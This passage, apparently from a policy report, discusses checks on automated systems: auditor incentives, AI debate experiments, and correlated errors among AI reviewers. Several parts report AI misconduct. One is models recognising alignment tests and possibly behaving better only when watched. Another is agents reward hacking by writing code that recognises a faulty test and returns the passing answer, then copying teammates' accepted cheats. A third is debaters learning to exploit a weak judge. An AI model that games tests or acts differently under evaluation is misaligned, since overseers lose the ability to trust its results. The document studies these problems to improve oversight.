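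An AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone programming it to. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Suspecting a test doesn't necessarily make a model behave better, but if it does, an auditor can run many tests and still learn little about how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect one.

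Suppose a model does something dangerous in 2% of tasks. An auditor who runs 300 realistic tests is almost certain to see it at least once. If the model recognises 95% of the tests and does nothing dangerous in those, only the other 15 can reveal the problem, and her chance of seeing it falls to about 26%. She might then report 300 clean results in good faith.

One remedy is to look inside the model. According to the *2026 May "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), Apollo Research and AVERI, an institute that promotes audits of frontier AI, want outside evaluators to have white-box access because models increasingly show signs of detecting that they are being evaluated. An evaluator might then find the internal activity associated with this detection, suppress it, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Identifying the right activity is difficult, however.

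The nearest equivalent to the road measurements is a random sample of what the model did for real customers, but Anthropic withholds customer data even from METR. A company could remove names before sharing such records, though it is difficult to remove everything that identifies a customer from long conversations.

This problem is much less serious for the systems that most agencies and employers use. A fraud model has already scored last year's claims, and it can't change those scores in response to an audit. An auditor who takes a random sample of the claims can therefore see how the system treated claimants. The agency can still falsify or delete records, but a person has to do it and may leave traces.

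### A trial of payment models for AI audits

A randomised trial could show whether Gujarat's results carry over to software. Hiring tools would be a good place to start, because there are many employers and an auditor's calculations are easy to repeat. A city could divide employers at random into four groups. In two groups, employers would choose and pay their auditors, and in the other two the city would assign auditors and pay them from a fund. Within each pair, auditors in one group would know that inspectors might re-check their work. The trial could then separate the effect of assignment and central payment from the effect of re-checks, which Duflo and colleagues couldn't do.

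To find out which audits were accurate, a second team with full access to the application records would have to repeat a random sample of audits from every group, including the groups whose auditors expected no re-checks, as in Gujarat. The results from those groups should not affect anyone's pay. If 29% of audits under the present system wrongly reported a clean result, about 135 audits in each group would give the trial an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 15%. Fewer than 40 per group would be enough to detect an effect as large as Gujarat's.

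The trial should also test whether auditors miss faults or suppress them. Researchers could plant known faults in copies of the software and automatically log every test the auditor runs. If none of her tests revealed a planted fault, she missed it. If a test did reveal the fault but she didn't report it, she either misunderstood the result or kept quiet. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical argument by Rahman for a similar method, in which an employer changes something at random and checks whether the monitor reports it.

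There are too few frontier AI companies to randomise in this way, but a company could secretly train flaws into several test models and give them to evaluators working under different terms. The terms would vary in whether evaluators need the company's approval to publish, and in whether they get white-box access or can only submit prompts. Someone outside the company would have to choose the flaws and hold the results.

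Laws such as Illinois's, which let companies hire their own auditors, would need to change if assigned auditors reported many more of the planted faults than auditors chosen by the company. If auditors in every group missed the same faults, new payment rules would achieve little, and legislators should focus on auditors' access instead.

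## Does argument between opponents help a judge decide correctly?

A claimant's lawyer has no contract with the agency to protect, so she has little reason to keep quiet about its faults. Supporters of adversarial review also expect that opponents will find more evidence than a neutral investigator would, and that judges who hear both sides will decide more accurately. Researchers have tested these predictions with students who played lawyers and litigants, and more recently with AI systems that argued before human and AI judges.

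### Do partisans search harder?

Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, asked 104 first-year law students to act as attorneys in a stabbing case where the main issue was self-defence. The students bought facts with points they believed were worth money, and each fact cost more than the last. The experimenters told half the students to win for a client, with pay that depended partly on the verdict, and the other half to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. They also controlled what share of the facts favoured each student's side.

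Partisan students searched no harder than neutral ones when at least half the facts favoured their side. When only a quarter did, partisans bought about 26 facts each and neutral students about 20. Advocates may therefore search harder than neutral investigators mainly when most of the facts are against them, which is a narrower advantage than their supporters usually claim.

Partisans passed on almost nothing that hurt their clients, so what reached the judge depended on who was on the other side.

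| Attorneys | Facts found that favour side A | Facts presented that favour side A |
|---|---|---|
| Both neutral | 25% | 25% |
| Both partisan | 25% | 36% |
| Both partisan | 50% | 50% |
| A partisan for A and a neutral attorney | 25% | 33% |
| A partisan for A and a neutral attorney | 50% | 60% |
| A partisan for A and a neutral attorney | 75% | 88% |

Having two opposing partisans helps whichever side the early evidence is against. This is useful if the early evidence is unrepresentative, as it might be when an agency's file records every reason to suspect a claimant and few reasons to believe her. If the early evidence is representative, it makes a strong case look weaker than it is. A lone partisan always tilts the evidence toward his own side. Lind and colleagues also found that pairs of partisans presented no more distinct facts than neutral pairs did. They measured only the evidence,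 so their experiment doesn't show which arrangement leads to better verdicts.

### Secrets and clues

Block, Parker and colleagues (2010) measured verdicts in a series of experiments over several years, reported in *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes*. According to Guerra, Maraki and colleagues (2022), in *Deterrence, settlement, and litigation under adversarial versus inquisitorial systems*, the judge in the adversarial version stayed passive until the decision, and the two parties controlled all the evidence. In the inquisitorial version, the judge ran the inquiry and the parties were only witnesses. The party who deserved to lose knew a fact that would discredit him.

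When one party knew a fact and the other knew nothing about it, inquisitorial procedure uncovered the fact more often and led to more accurate decisions. When the other party had a clue to the fact, adversarial procedure did better on both counts.

A likely reason is that an opponent needs to know what to ask about. Suppose an agency knows it matched a claimant's record to a stranger's wages. If the claimant doesn't know this, she won't ask about it, and the agency's lawyer won't bring it up. A judge who controls the questioning can ask where the wage figure came from. But if the claimant has seen a letter naming an employer she never worked for, she knows what to ask, and she has more reason than the judge to keep asking.

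Many hearings end without anyone proving the decisive fact. In Shin's model, adversarial judges do well in those cases because they draw conclusions from a well-informed party's silence. Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, found that the people who played judges did not reason this way. According to Guerra and colleagues, when the decisive fact stayed hidden, inquisitorial judges were more accurate and adversarial judges were more inclined to split the money equally.

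This weakens the theoretical case considerably. In the earlier example of Shin's argument, a judge who interprets silence correctly errs in 5% of cases. If she tosses a coin whenever both parties are silent, she errs in 20%, which is no better than the neutral investigator. Ordering repayment of half the alleged debt would make an honest claimant pay money she never owed. A legislature can avoid depending on each judge's inferences by placing the burden of proof on the operator in law, so that an operator that proves nothing loses.

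### What opponents spend

Adversarial procedure can also be expensive. Guerra and colleagues had 234 students in Lausanne play doctors and patients. A doctor could pay to take care, which cut the chance of harming the patient from 50% to 10%. If a dispute over damages of 100 units went to court, each side chose how much to spend, and the bigger spender won. The party in the right got a head start of 20 units in the adversarial version and 70 in the inquisitorial one. The larger head start represented a judge who finds out more for herself.

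| | Adversarial | Inquisitorial |
|---|---|---|
| Spending per litigant, with no chance to settle | 53.1 | 40.6 |
| Spending per litigant after settlement talks failed | 74.6 | 50.9 |
| Disputes settled | 51.0% | 43.5% |
| Doctors who took care, with no chance to settle | 44.6% | 56.0% |
| Doctors who took care, with a chance to settle | 50.2% | 56.8% |

When they could not settle, two litigants in the adversarial version together spent about 106 units fighting over 100. The inquisitorial version seemed to make doctors more careful, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for what being careful cost each doctor. Careful doctors also won more often under the inquisitorial rule, but the head start made that likely, so the result is little evidence of whether real investigating judges find the truth. The game also left out the cost of the judge's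 work, which taxpayers would have to fund.

The higher settlement rate in the adversarial version is good for the two parties but not necessarily for anyone else. If an agency restores one claimant's payments to avoid a hearing, no tribunal examines the model that flagged her.

### AI debates before human judges

Experiments on AI debate usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer. The researchers, who know the right answer, commonly assign it to the consultant half the time and the wrong answer the other half.

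Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people to judge factual claims about COVID-19. Half accepted the scientific consensus on the disease and half were sceptical. Copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued for three rounds with cited sources, and the judges could question them. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies.

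Debate helped largely by keeping judges from abandoning right answers. When judges began with the right answer and met a consultant who argued for the wrong one, 49% kept the right answer. Judges with mainstream beliefs switched from right to wrong in 23% of consultancies and 9% of debates. Their final accuracy was 15 percentage points higher with debate than with consultancy. Among sceptics the advantage was about 5 points, which could be due to chance.

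*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on ten scientific and technological subjects that few of them would know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). One copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one, in three short turns each. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% among people who talked to a consultant.

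The debate group's low starting point makes its gain look more impressive than it is. There were only two possible answers, so people who ignored the debate and tossed a coin would have risen from 41% to about 50%, which is where the consultancy group started. It is fairer to compare the final figures, which differ by about nine points. The published percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people, and with groups that small, a nine-point gap would arise by chance about a quarter of the time if the two methods were equally good. Rahman and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that debate beats consultancy, because its groups started much closer together and judged many more cases.

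Carro and colleagues also looked at whether several judges do better than one. They combined the answers of people who had read debates into group votes. When confident people's votes counted for more, the group decisions were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% afterwards. The accuracy of simple majority votes rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. Discussion brought no similar gain in groups of two to four who talked about the question after reading a debate, where accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. The voting figures come from recombining answers, not from panels that met to vote, so a real panel could behave differently.

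Judges who read debates were also more likely to be right when they were confident. Overall, 61% of their answers were correct, compared with 75% of the answers they gave with a confidence of 85 or more out of 100. Only 28% of answers had ratings that high. A tribunal could use such ratings to decide which cases to review again, though at that threshold it would have to review most of them.

### AI judges

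Human judges are too slow to check millions of AI outputs, so researchers also want to know whether a weaker AI model can judge a debate between stronger ones. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles whose answers a computer can check. A stronger model proposed a solution, and a second copy of it acted as critic but was free to agree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct.

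Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy in three pairs and made no detectable difference in the other two. The score, called macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so it differs from accuracy. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves everything is 70% accurate but scores 41 out of 100.

Only the three successful pairs met both conditions: the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and its presence made the judge less likely to work through the problem itself. One judge did so in at least 67% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed from consultancies. With a critic present, that share fell to 31% or less, and the judge mostly summarised what the critic had said. Five pairs are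 too few to establish a rule, and the successful pairs were also the most capable, so general ability might explain part of the difference.

The critic's opening statement produced nearly all of the gain. In the successful pairs, judges who saw only the opening statements gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. On the programming problems, using two independent consultants instead of one did not close the gap with debate, because the judge needed a critic to check the solution rather than more advocacy.

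Carro and colleagues found that debate helped AI judges less. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which may be due to chance, and that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Many of these models had already learned the facts, so debate could do little except change their correct answers to wrong ones.

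Discussion among AI judges did not reliably improve their accuracy. When Carro and colleagues had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss a debate until they agreed, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. These judges had instructions to hold either a true or a false view of the subject, which is why they started near 50%. Judges in the minority tended to give in, more often when they were right than when they were wrong. In panels built from different models, the pattern reversed, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. Those judges also had different personas, so it is unclear which kind of variety helped.

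### What counts as the alternative

Debate can easily outperform a consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time, but most people who consult an AI system expect it to be right much more often than that. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested this more realistic case with 192 people who answered questions on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. They told participants that the AI system was right most of the time, and it was right on three of each person's four questions. All participants could talk to it freely, and half first read its arguments for both possible answers.

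| Study | Before | After arguments for both answers | After a single adviser | How often the adviser was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63% (debate), 61% (adviser) | 70% | 60% | About half the time |
| Carro and colleagues | 41% (debate), 51% (adviser) | 58% | 49% | About half the time |
| Recchia and colleagues | 55% | 73% | 69% | Three-quarters of the time |

Recchia and colleagues found no reliable overall benefit from showing people both arguments. Accepting the system's answer every time would have produced a score of 75%, higher than either group's. The arguments did help on questions the system got wrong, because people who had read both sides were less inclined to follow it, but they were also less inclined to follow it when it was right.

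Rahman and colleagues' figures can be used to estimate how often a single consultant must be right to match debate. Their judges were right 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 37% of the time when it was wrong. If the consultant is right with probability *q*, the judges' accuracy is 0.84*q* + 0.37(1 − *q*), which exceeds the 70% achieved with debate when *q* is above about 0.7. With a consultant that is right 90% of the time, judges would be right about 79% of the time, but they would reach 90% if they always believed it.

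Debate is therefore most useful when the judge can't assume that a single adviser is honest and well informed, such as when an agency explains its own decision. The same reasoning suggests that a tribunal with a reliable neutral expert may gain little from hearing a second expert argue the opposite.

### Equally persuasive opponents

Hackenburg and colleagues found in June 2026 that AI systems out-persuade expert humans. If both sides have equally persuasive systems, the effects might cancel out, leaving the judge to decide on the evidence. To see when this works, suppose in a simple model that a judge scores each side's case, and that the side that is right starts one point ahead. Each advocate's performance also varies randomly, with a standard deviation of one point.

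| Change to the advocates | Chance that the side in the right wins |
|---|---|
| None | 76% |
| Both improve by two points | 76% |
| Only the advocate for the wrong side improves by two points | 24% |
| Both improve equally, but their performance varies twice as much | 64% |

Equal improvements in both advocates' persuasiveness cancel out on average. But if very persuasive advocates only sometimes find a brilliant misleading argument, the judge's decision depends more on luck, even though neither side has an advantage.

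Experiments by Khan and colleagues suggest that greater skill on both sides can help the judge instead of cancelling out. Their debaters had read a text that the judge could not see. Carro and colleagues report that judges in these experiments became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, presumably because a skilled debater could use the text to expose a false claim. But when a consultant argued without an opponent, Recchia and colleagues note, judges agreed with stronger consultants more often and became less accurate as a result.

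The result may not hold for debaters that are better at deception. Carro and colleagues used ordinary chatbots, which developers had trained to be truthful, and had to require them to stick to their assigned side. A system trained to win might defend a falsehood far better. Carro and colleagues cite work by Wells and colleagues in which training debaters against a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge's mistakes.

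### Unequal parties at a benefits tribunal

None of these debates matched a strong advocate against a weak one, which is the normal situation when a claimant challenges a welfare agency. A claimant with a letter and whatever help she can find faces an agency with lawyers, the records and perhaps an AI system to draft its case.

The gap in information may be easier to fix than the gap in money. As long as only the agency knows how its software reached a decision, the dispute resembles the experiments in which inquisitorial procedure did better. If the agency has to send the claimant the data it used and the reason for the flag, she has a clue to follow, and adversarial procedure becomes more useful. Disclosure won't help much if she can't interpret what she receives, so some claimants will still need a tribunal that asks for the records itself.

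In *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, Demougin and Deffains (2008) conclude from a theoretical model that adversarial procedure achieves a given level of justice at lower social cost than inquisitorial procedure, in which the state controls all spending on investigation. But under adversarial procedure, the parties' wealth limits what they can spend on investigation, which can produce large inequalities.

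Under Guerra and colleagues' rules, a judge's own work can matter a lot to a poor litigant. Suppose a claimant is in the right but can spend only 10 units. The agency beats her by spending more than 30 if she has the adversarial head start of 20, but it has to spend more than 80 if she has the inquisitorial head start of 70.

A neutral official may not be an adequate substitute for the claimant's own advocate. In Lind and colleagues' experiment, when only one side had a partisan, evenly balanced evidence became 60–40 in that side's favour. An advocate can also protect the claimant under questioning. Fluet and Lanzi (2021) show in a theoretical model that hostile cross-examination too often makes the truth look like a lie, and that the judge learns more if the witness's own advocate can question her again afterwards. For example, an honest claimant who forgot to mention a small bank account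 may look like a fraudster until someone asks her why she didn't mention it.

The help she needs might not be very expensive. If Elasky and colleagues' result carries over from AI judges to human ones, a single written critique of the agency's case could achieve most of what a long exchange would. The critic would have to be better than the tribunal at spotting the agency's errors, as a specialist welfare adviser might be. The tribunal would also have to check the objections against the records, because it would gain little from the critique if it only summarised both sides.

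Accuracy figures from experiments are also a poor guide to whether a tribunal does more good than harm. Suppose that all 5,850 people flagged by the fraud model appeal, and the tribunal decides 70% of cases correctly whether the claimant is honest or not. It would reject 1,485 of the 4,950 honest claimants and accept 270 of the 900 fraudulent ones, making 1,755 errors in total. Allowing every appeal without a hearing would result in 900 errors. Even after a good debate, a judge who treats the two sides as equally likely to be right will do badly when the agency is usually wrong.

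### A trial in real appeals

A randomised trial could test these conclusions on real claimants. A tribunal service could create four groups by varying two things independently: whether the claimant gets a trained adviser with access to the agency's file, and whether the parties or a tribunal investigator gather the evidence. There are usually too few advisers for everyone who wants one, so allocating them by lottery would not reduce the total help the service could offer.

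A separate team would reinvestigate every case in the trial without knowing who won. If the trial only counted successful appeals, an adviser who helped fraudulent claimants win would look as effective as one who helped honest claimants. The team would report wrongful rejections and wrongful acceptances separately, along with the cost of each procedure. If tribunals now decide 30% of these cases wrongly, about 300 cases in each group would give the trial an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 20%. To test whether an adviser makes a ten-point larger difference when there is no investigator, the trial would need roughly twice as many cases in each group.

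Researchers could study unequal persuasion more cheaply in a laboratory. They could have AI systems of different strengths argue old benefit cases, whose right answers are known, before human judges. In half the cases, the stronger system would defend the wrong decision. The researchers could also give one system the full file and the other only the claimant's letter, which would separate the effects of skill and information. If judges did badly mainly when the weaker system lacked the file, disclosing more of the file to claimants would help them more than giving them a better chatbot.

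## Are the sources really independent?

An ombudsman, a newspaper and a university team will miss the same fault if they all rely on the same information, though supporters of plural sources assume that they are unlikely to do so. A reader who sees ten headlines may not realise that they all come from one press release.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed conditions under which larger groups make better decisions. His result assumes that a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them right, and that every member has the same chance of being right, above 50%. It also assumes that their errors are independent, so one member's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. The majority is then more likely to be right in a larger group (counting only odd numbers of members, to avoid ties), and its chance of being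 right approaches 100% as the group grows.

If five reviewers each independently decide 70% of claims correctly, the majority is right 83.7% of the time (10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵). With 25 reviewers, it is right about 98% of the time. But if in half the cases all five copy one source, such as a caseworker's summary, that is also right 70% of the time, the majority is right in 76.8% of cases (0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 83.7%). Even with an unlimited number of reviewers, the majority would be right in only 85% of cases, because reviewers can't correct the summary's errors when they all copy it.

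Reviewers who never talk to each other can still make the same mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that a secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another but doesn't make their errors independent, since they may have heard the same lying witness or learned the same faulty method. If an agency's file lists a stranger's wages as a claimant's, most reviewers who read only the file will be misled. If each has a 30% chance of being right about such a case, a majority of five will be right 16% of the time, and adding reviewers lowers that figure.

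Outside checks seldom rely on a majority vote, however. An ombudsman who can prove a fault doesn't need most newspapers to agree, so it is enough for one source to find it. Copying harms this kind of check even more than it harms a vote. If five channels each have an independent 30% chance of finding a fault, there is an 83% chance that at least one will. If all five rely on the same report half the time, the chance falls to 57%, and adding more such channels can't raise it above 65%.

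### The effective number of sources

Suppose the correlation between any two sources' errors is *r*, which is 0 if one source's errors don't help predict the other's and 1 if the two always err together. Then *n* sources provide as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. This is because the average of *n* independent estimates has 1/*n* of the variance of a single estimate, while the average of *n* correlated estimates has (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* of it.

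| Correlation of errors | Three sources are worth | Ten sources are worth | Any number is worth at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

In the copying example *r* is 0.5, so the five reviewers are worth about 1.7 independent ones. The formula assumes all the sources are equally accurate and is only a rough guide to majority votes. It still shows that an eleventh source of the same kind adds almost nothing when *r* is 0.5, while a source whose errors are unrelated to the others' can add a lot.

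### AI reviewers make the same mistakes

Using several AI models from different companies as reviewers is cheap, but their errors may not be independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly chose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models that had answered 14,042 questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the wrong answers. In a second set, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even quite different models would probably agree more often than random choice would predict.

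More troublingly, accurate models made more similar errors than inaccurate ones, even when they came from different companies. An agency that bought the three best models on the market would therefore tend to get models that fail on the same cases. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models, using a measure that subtracts the agreement one would expect given only the models' accuracy.

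Goel and colleagues also had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of those from a Llama model made by Meta. The Llama model had done better on a multiple-choice version of the questions, by 51% to 41%. This correlation doesn't prove that similarity caused the higher marks, but a judge that would give the same wrong answer itself will naturally mark it as right.

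*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports a test in which nine models from seven companies judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have reached about 94%. The best single model scored 71.8%, so the other eight added almost nothing. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, though independent judges who all agreed would almost certainly have been right.

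Kohli tried several remedies. Rewording the instructions made no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Giving the more accurate judges more weight added 0.2 points. In each of the three pairs of models with the most similar errors, the two models came from different companies, so buying from more vendors would not have solved the problem.

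Automated judges with different designs can still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares ordinary language models, which reason in words before they give a verdict, with "decision models", which return only a probability for each permitted answer. On the 84 errors about which one decision model, Jev, was most confident, three language models gave the same wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were independent. For a second decision model, the figures were 86% and 48%.

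Some of those errors are debatable, because the human raters who supplied the right answers had often disagreed with each other. The practical result is clearer. An operator might let Jev decide the easy cases and send the doubtful ones to a language model. With the cheaper language models that the researchers mainly tested, this saved money but never beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points, even when they used the right answers to choose the cut-off.

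Forecasts show an even higher correlation. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations between 0.1 and 0.3, which would make three people worth 1.9 to 2.5. The human figures come from other questions, and part of any such correlation is unavoidable because everyone who thinks an event unlikely errs in the same direction if it happens, but the gap is still large.

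### Agents that copy a teammate's cheating

Reviewers who start out independent can lose their independence if they see one another's work. Vaid (2026) tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The agent could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or it could break its instructions by writing code that recognised the test and returned the answer needed to pass.

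Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, marked as accepted or rejected. Among those who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid planted a single cheat in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

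Agents still copied cheats that had been rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record cheated too. Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came before anyone had accepted or rejected the cheat. After such a warning, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% when the same warning came after the record showed the cheat as accepted.

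Most of these experiments used one OpenAI model, and all the tasks were programming problems. Another model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 trials. Still, if 256 agents reviewed an agency's fraud flags and shared a log of earlier approvals, the agency couldn't count them as 256 independent checks. Many of the agents might copy a careless approval if the log showed that it had gone through.

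### When everyone uses the best tool

Even an accurate tool can make decisions worse if everyone uses it, which is the main result of *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021). Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates with either its own recruiter or a shared algorithm, which is more accurate than either recruiter. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

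Suppose there are three candidates, one outstanding and two equally mediocre. A recruiter ranks the outstanding candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. An algorithm ranks that candidate first 70% of the time, second 15% and last 15%.

| Who ranks the candidates | Firm 1's chance of hiring the best | Firm 2's chance | Chance that either does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm's own recruiter | 44% | 44% | 88% |
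| The algorithm for firm 1, a recruiter for firm 2 | 50.5% | 40.5% | 91% |
| The algorithm for both | 42.5% | 42.5% | 85% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it, and both end up worse off than when they used their own recruiters. When both use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second has to take the next name on a list that may have ranked the best candidate too low. A separate recruiter would assess that candidate afresh. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two fairly natural conditions, this outcome can occur at any level of human accuracy.

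The trap exists only if the algorithm is not too much better than the recruiters. If it ranked the best candidate first 80% of the time and second 10% of the time, the two firms together would hire that person 90% of the time, compared with 88% when they use recruiters. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, similarly conclude that several algorithms give better information than one if the single algorithm is only about as good as each of them. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets a limit on the loss in a related hiring model and finds no grave risk to overall welfare. Accuracy also mattered in Kim and colleagues' simulations with real résumés. Employers did best when each used one of the latest models, although those models made similar errors, and worst when all of them shared one model chosen at random.

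Monoculture can harm applicants even when it benefits employers. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a different AI model. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been unrelated, though some of those people were presumably unsuitable for the job. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that most research looks at one employer at a time, as New York's bias audits do. Twenty separate audits could therefore find no problems even if the same people were rejected by every employer.

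### Do human channels fare better?

People's errors seem to be less alike than AI models' errors, though far from independent. For comparison with the nine AI judges, Kohli estimated that ten human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. This makes the humans look more independent than they were, because Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as correct, so a mistake that most of them made counted as the right answer. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) had people diagnose cancer without AI and combined their answers into committees. The members were right 67.8% of the time on average and the committees 70.5%, but with independent errors the committees would have reached 75.6%.

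Many news outlets copy reports from other outlets. Cagé, Hervé and Viaud (2019), in *The Production of Information in an Online World*, traced how stories spread through French online media in 2013 and found that other outlets reproduced a quarter of them within four minutes. According to the study's 2017 version, only 32.6% of the content was original. Readers' choices partly offset this, since original content made up 57.8% of what they read. Copying also spreads true stories, so it can help publicise a fault that someone has already exposed, but it doesn't help to find new ones.

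Official bodies can depend on one another just as much. Suppose an auditor wrongly reports that most people flagged by the fraud model are guilty. A minister quotes the report, newspapers quote the minister, and a court defers to the agency because it passed an audit. The public sees four institutions agree, but only the auditor looked at any claims. AI could strengthen this dependence. The investigators of OpenAI's July break-in had AI agents do much of their analysis, and if several evaluators used the same model for that, their reports could all miss the same things.

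AI could also make people's errors less alike. In *Tool and Trainer?*, people who had AI advice during diagnosis shared fewer mistakes than people without it, and combining their answers improved accuracy more. A shared tool may have this effect when it corrects errors that most people make. Pairing a person with a model might also help, because the two may err under different conditions. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that doctors err more when they are tired, while models may change their answer if someone reorders the same facts. But models learn from text that people wrote and may have picked up the same biases. Spiro found hints of this, as the models were most biased on subjects similar to those on which human forecasters had been biased before ChatGPT existed.

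### How to get independent sources and test them

The surest way to make sources independent is to give them different data. An ombudsman's complaint files and a random sample of reinvestigated claims can contradict the agency's figures, which more analysis of those figures can't do. Different methods help when the data come from one place. Measuring emissions on the road avoided the mistake about Volkswagen's cars that a second laboratory would have repeated. Bodies with different duties may also look for different things. New York's Comptroller, for example, found possible breaches of the hiring-software law that the city's own department had missed.

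Funding is harder to arrange. A common fund frees evaluators from the companies they examine, but if it pays all of them, they all have a reason not to offend whoever runs it. Two or three funds with separate boards would reduce that risk. Vaid's results also suggest having each AI reviewer record its verdict before it sees anyone else's, which would take little effort. Engineers may be able to train some independence into the models. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) proposes a way to limit how often individually accurate models are wrong together.

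An independent source also has to be accurate enough. If one reviewer is right 80% of the time and two independent newcomers are each right 60% of the time, a majority vote of the three is right only 74% of the time, because the newcomers can outvote the better reviewer. The newcomers would be more useful if they flagged cases for a closer look instead of voting.

A regulator can measure independence by giving several reviewers the same cases and then establishing the right answers. Suppose two reviewers judge the same 1,000 reinvestigated claims and each gets 200 wrong.

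| | Reviewer B is right | Reviewer B is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A is right | 720 | 80 |
| Reviewer A is wrong | 80 | 120 |

If the two reviewers' errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 40 claims, but they are both wrong on 120. The correlation of their errors is (0.12 − 0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.8), or 0.5, so together they are worth about 1.3 independent reviewers. Independent reviewers of the same quality would agree 68% of the time. These two agree 84% of the time, which might reassure someone who looked only at agreement. In Kohli's data the estimates settled after about 200 cases, but reviewers who make fewer errors would need more cases.

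Ombudsmen and journalists don't judge the same list of cases, so a regulator would have to test them differently. It could trace each published claim back to whoever first established it and count the origins instead of the reports. For channels that test the software directly, it could compare which planted faults each one finds, as in the trial proposed for auditors. If three channels each miss 30% of the faults independently, all three will miss the same fault in about 3 cases out of 100. If they all miss the same 15, they share a blind spot, and those faults are the best guide to what kind of source to add.

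## Which checks exposed harmful automated systems?

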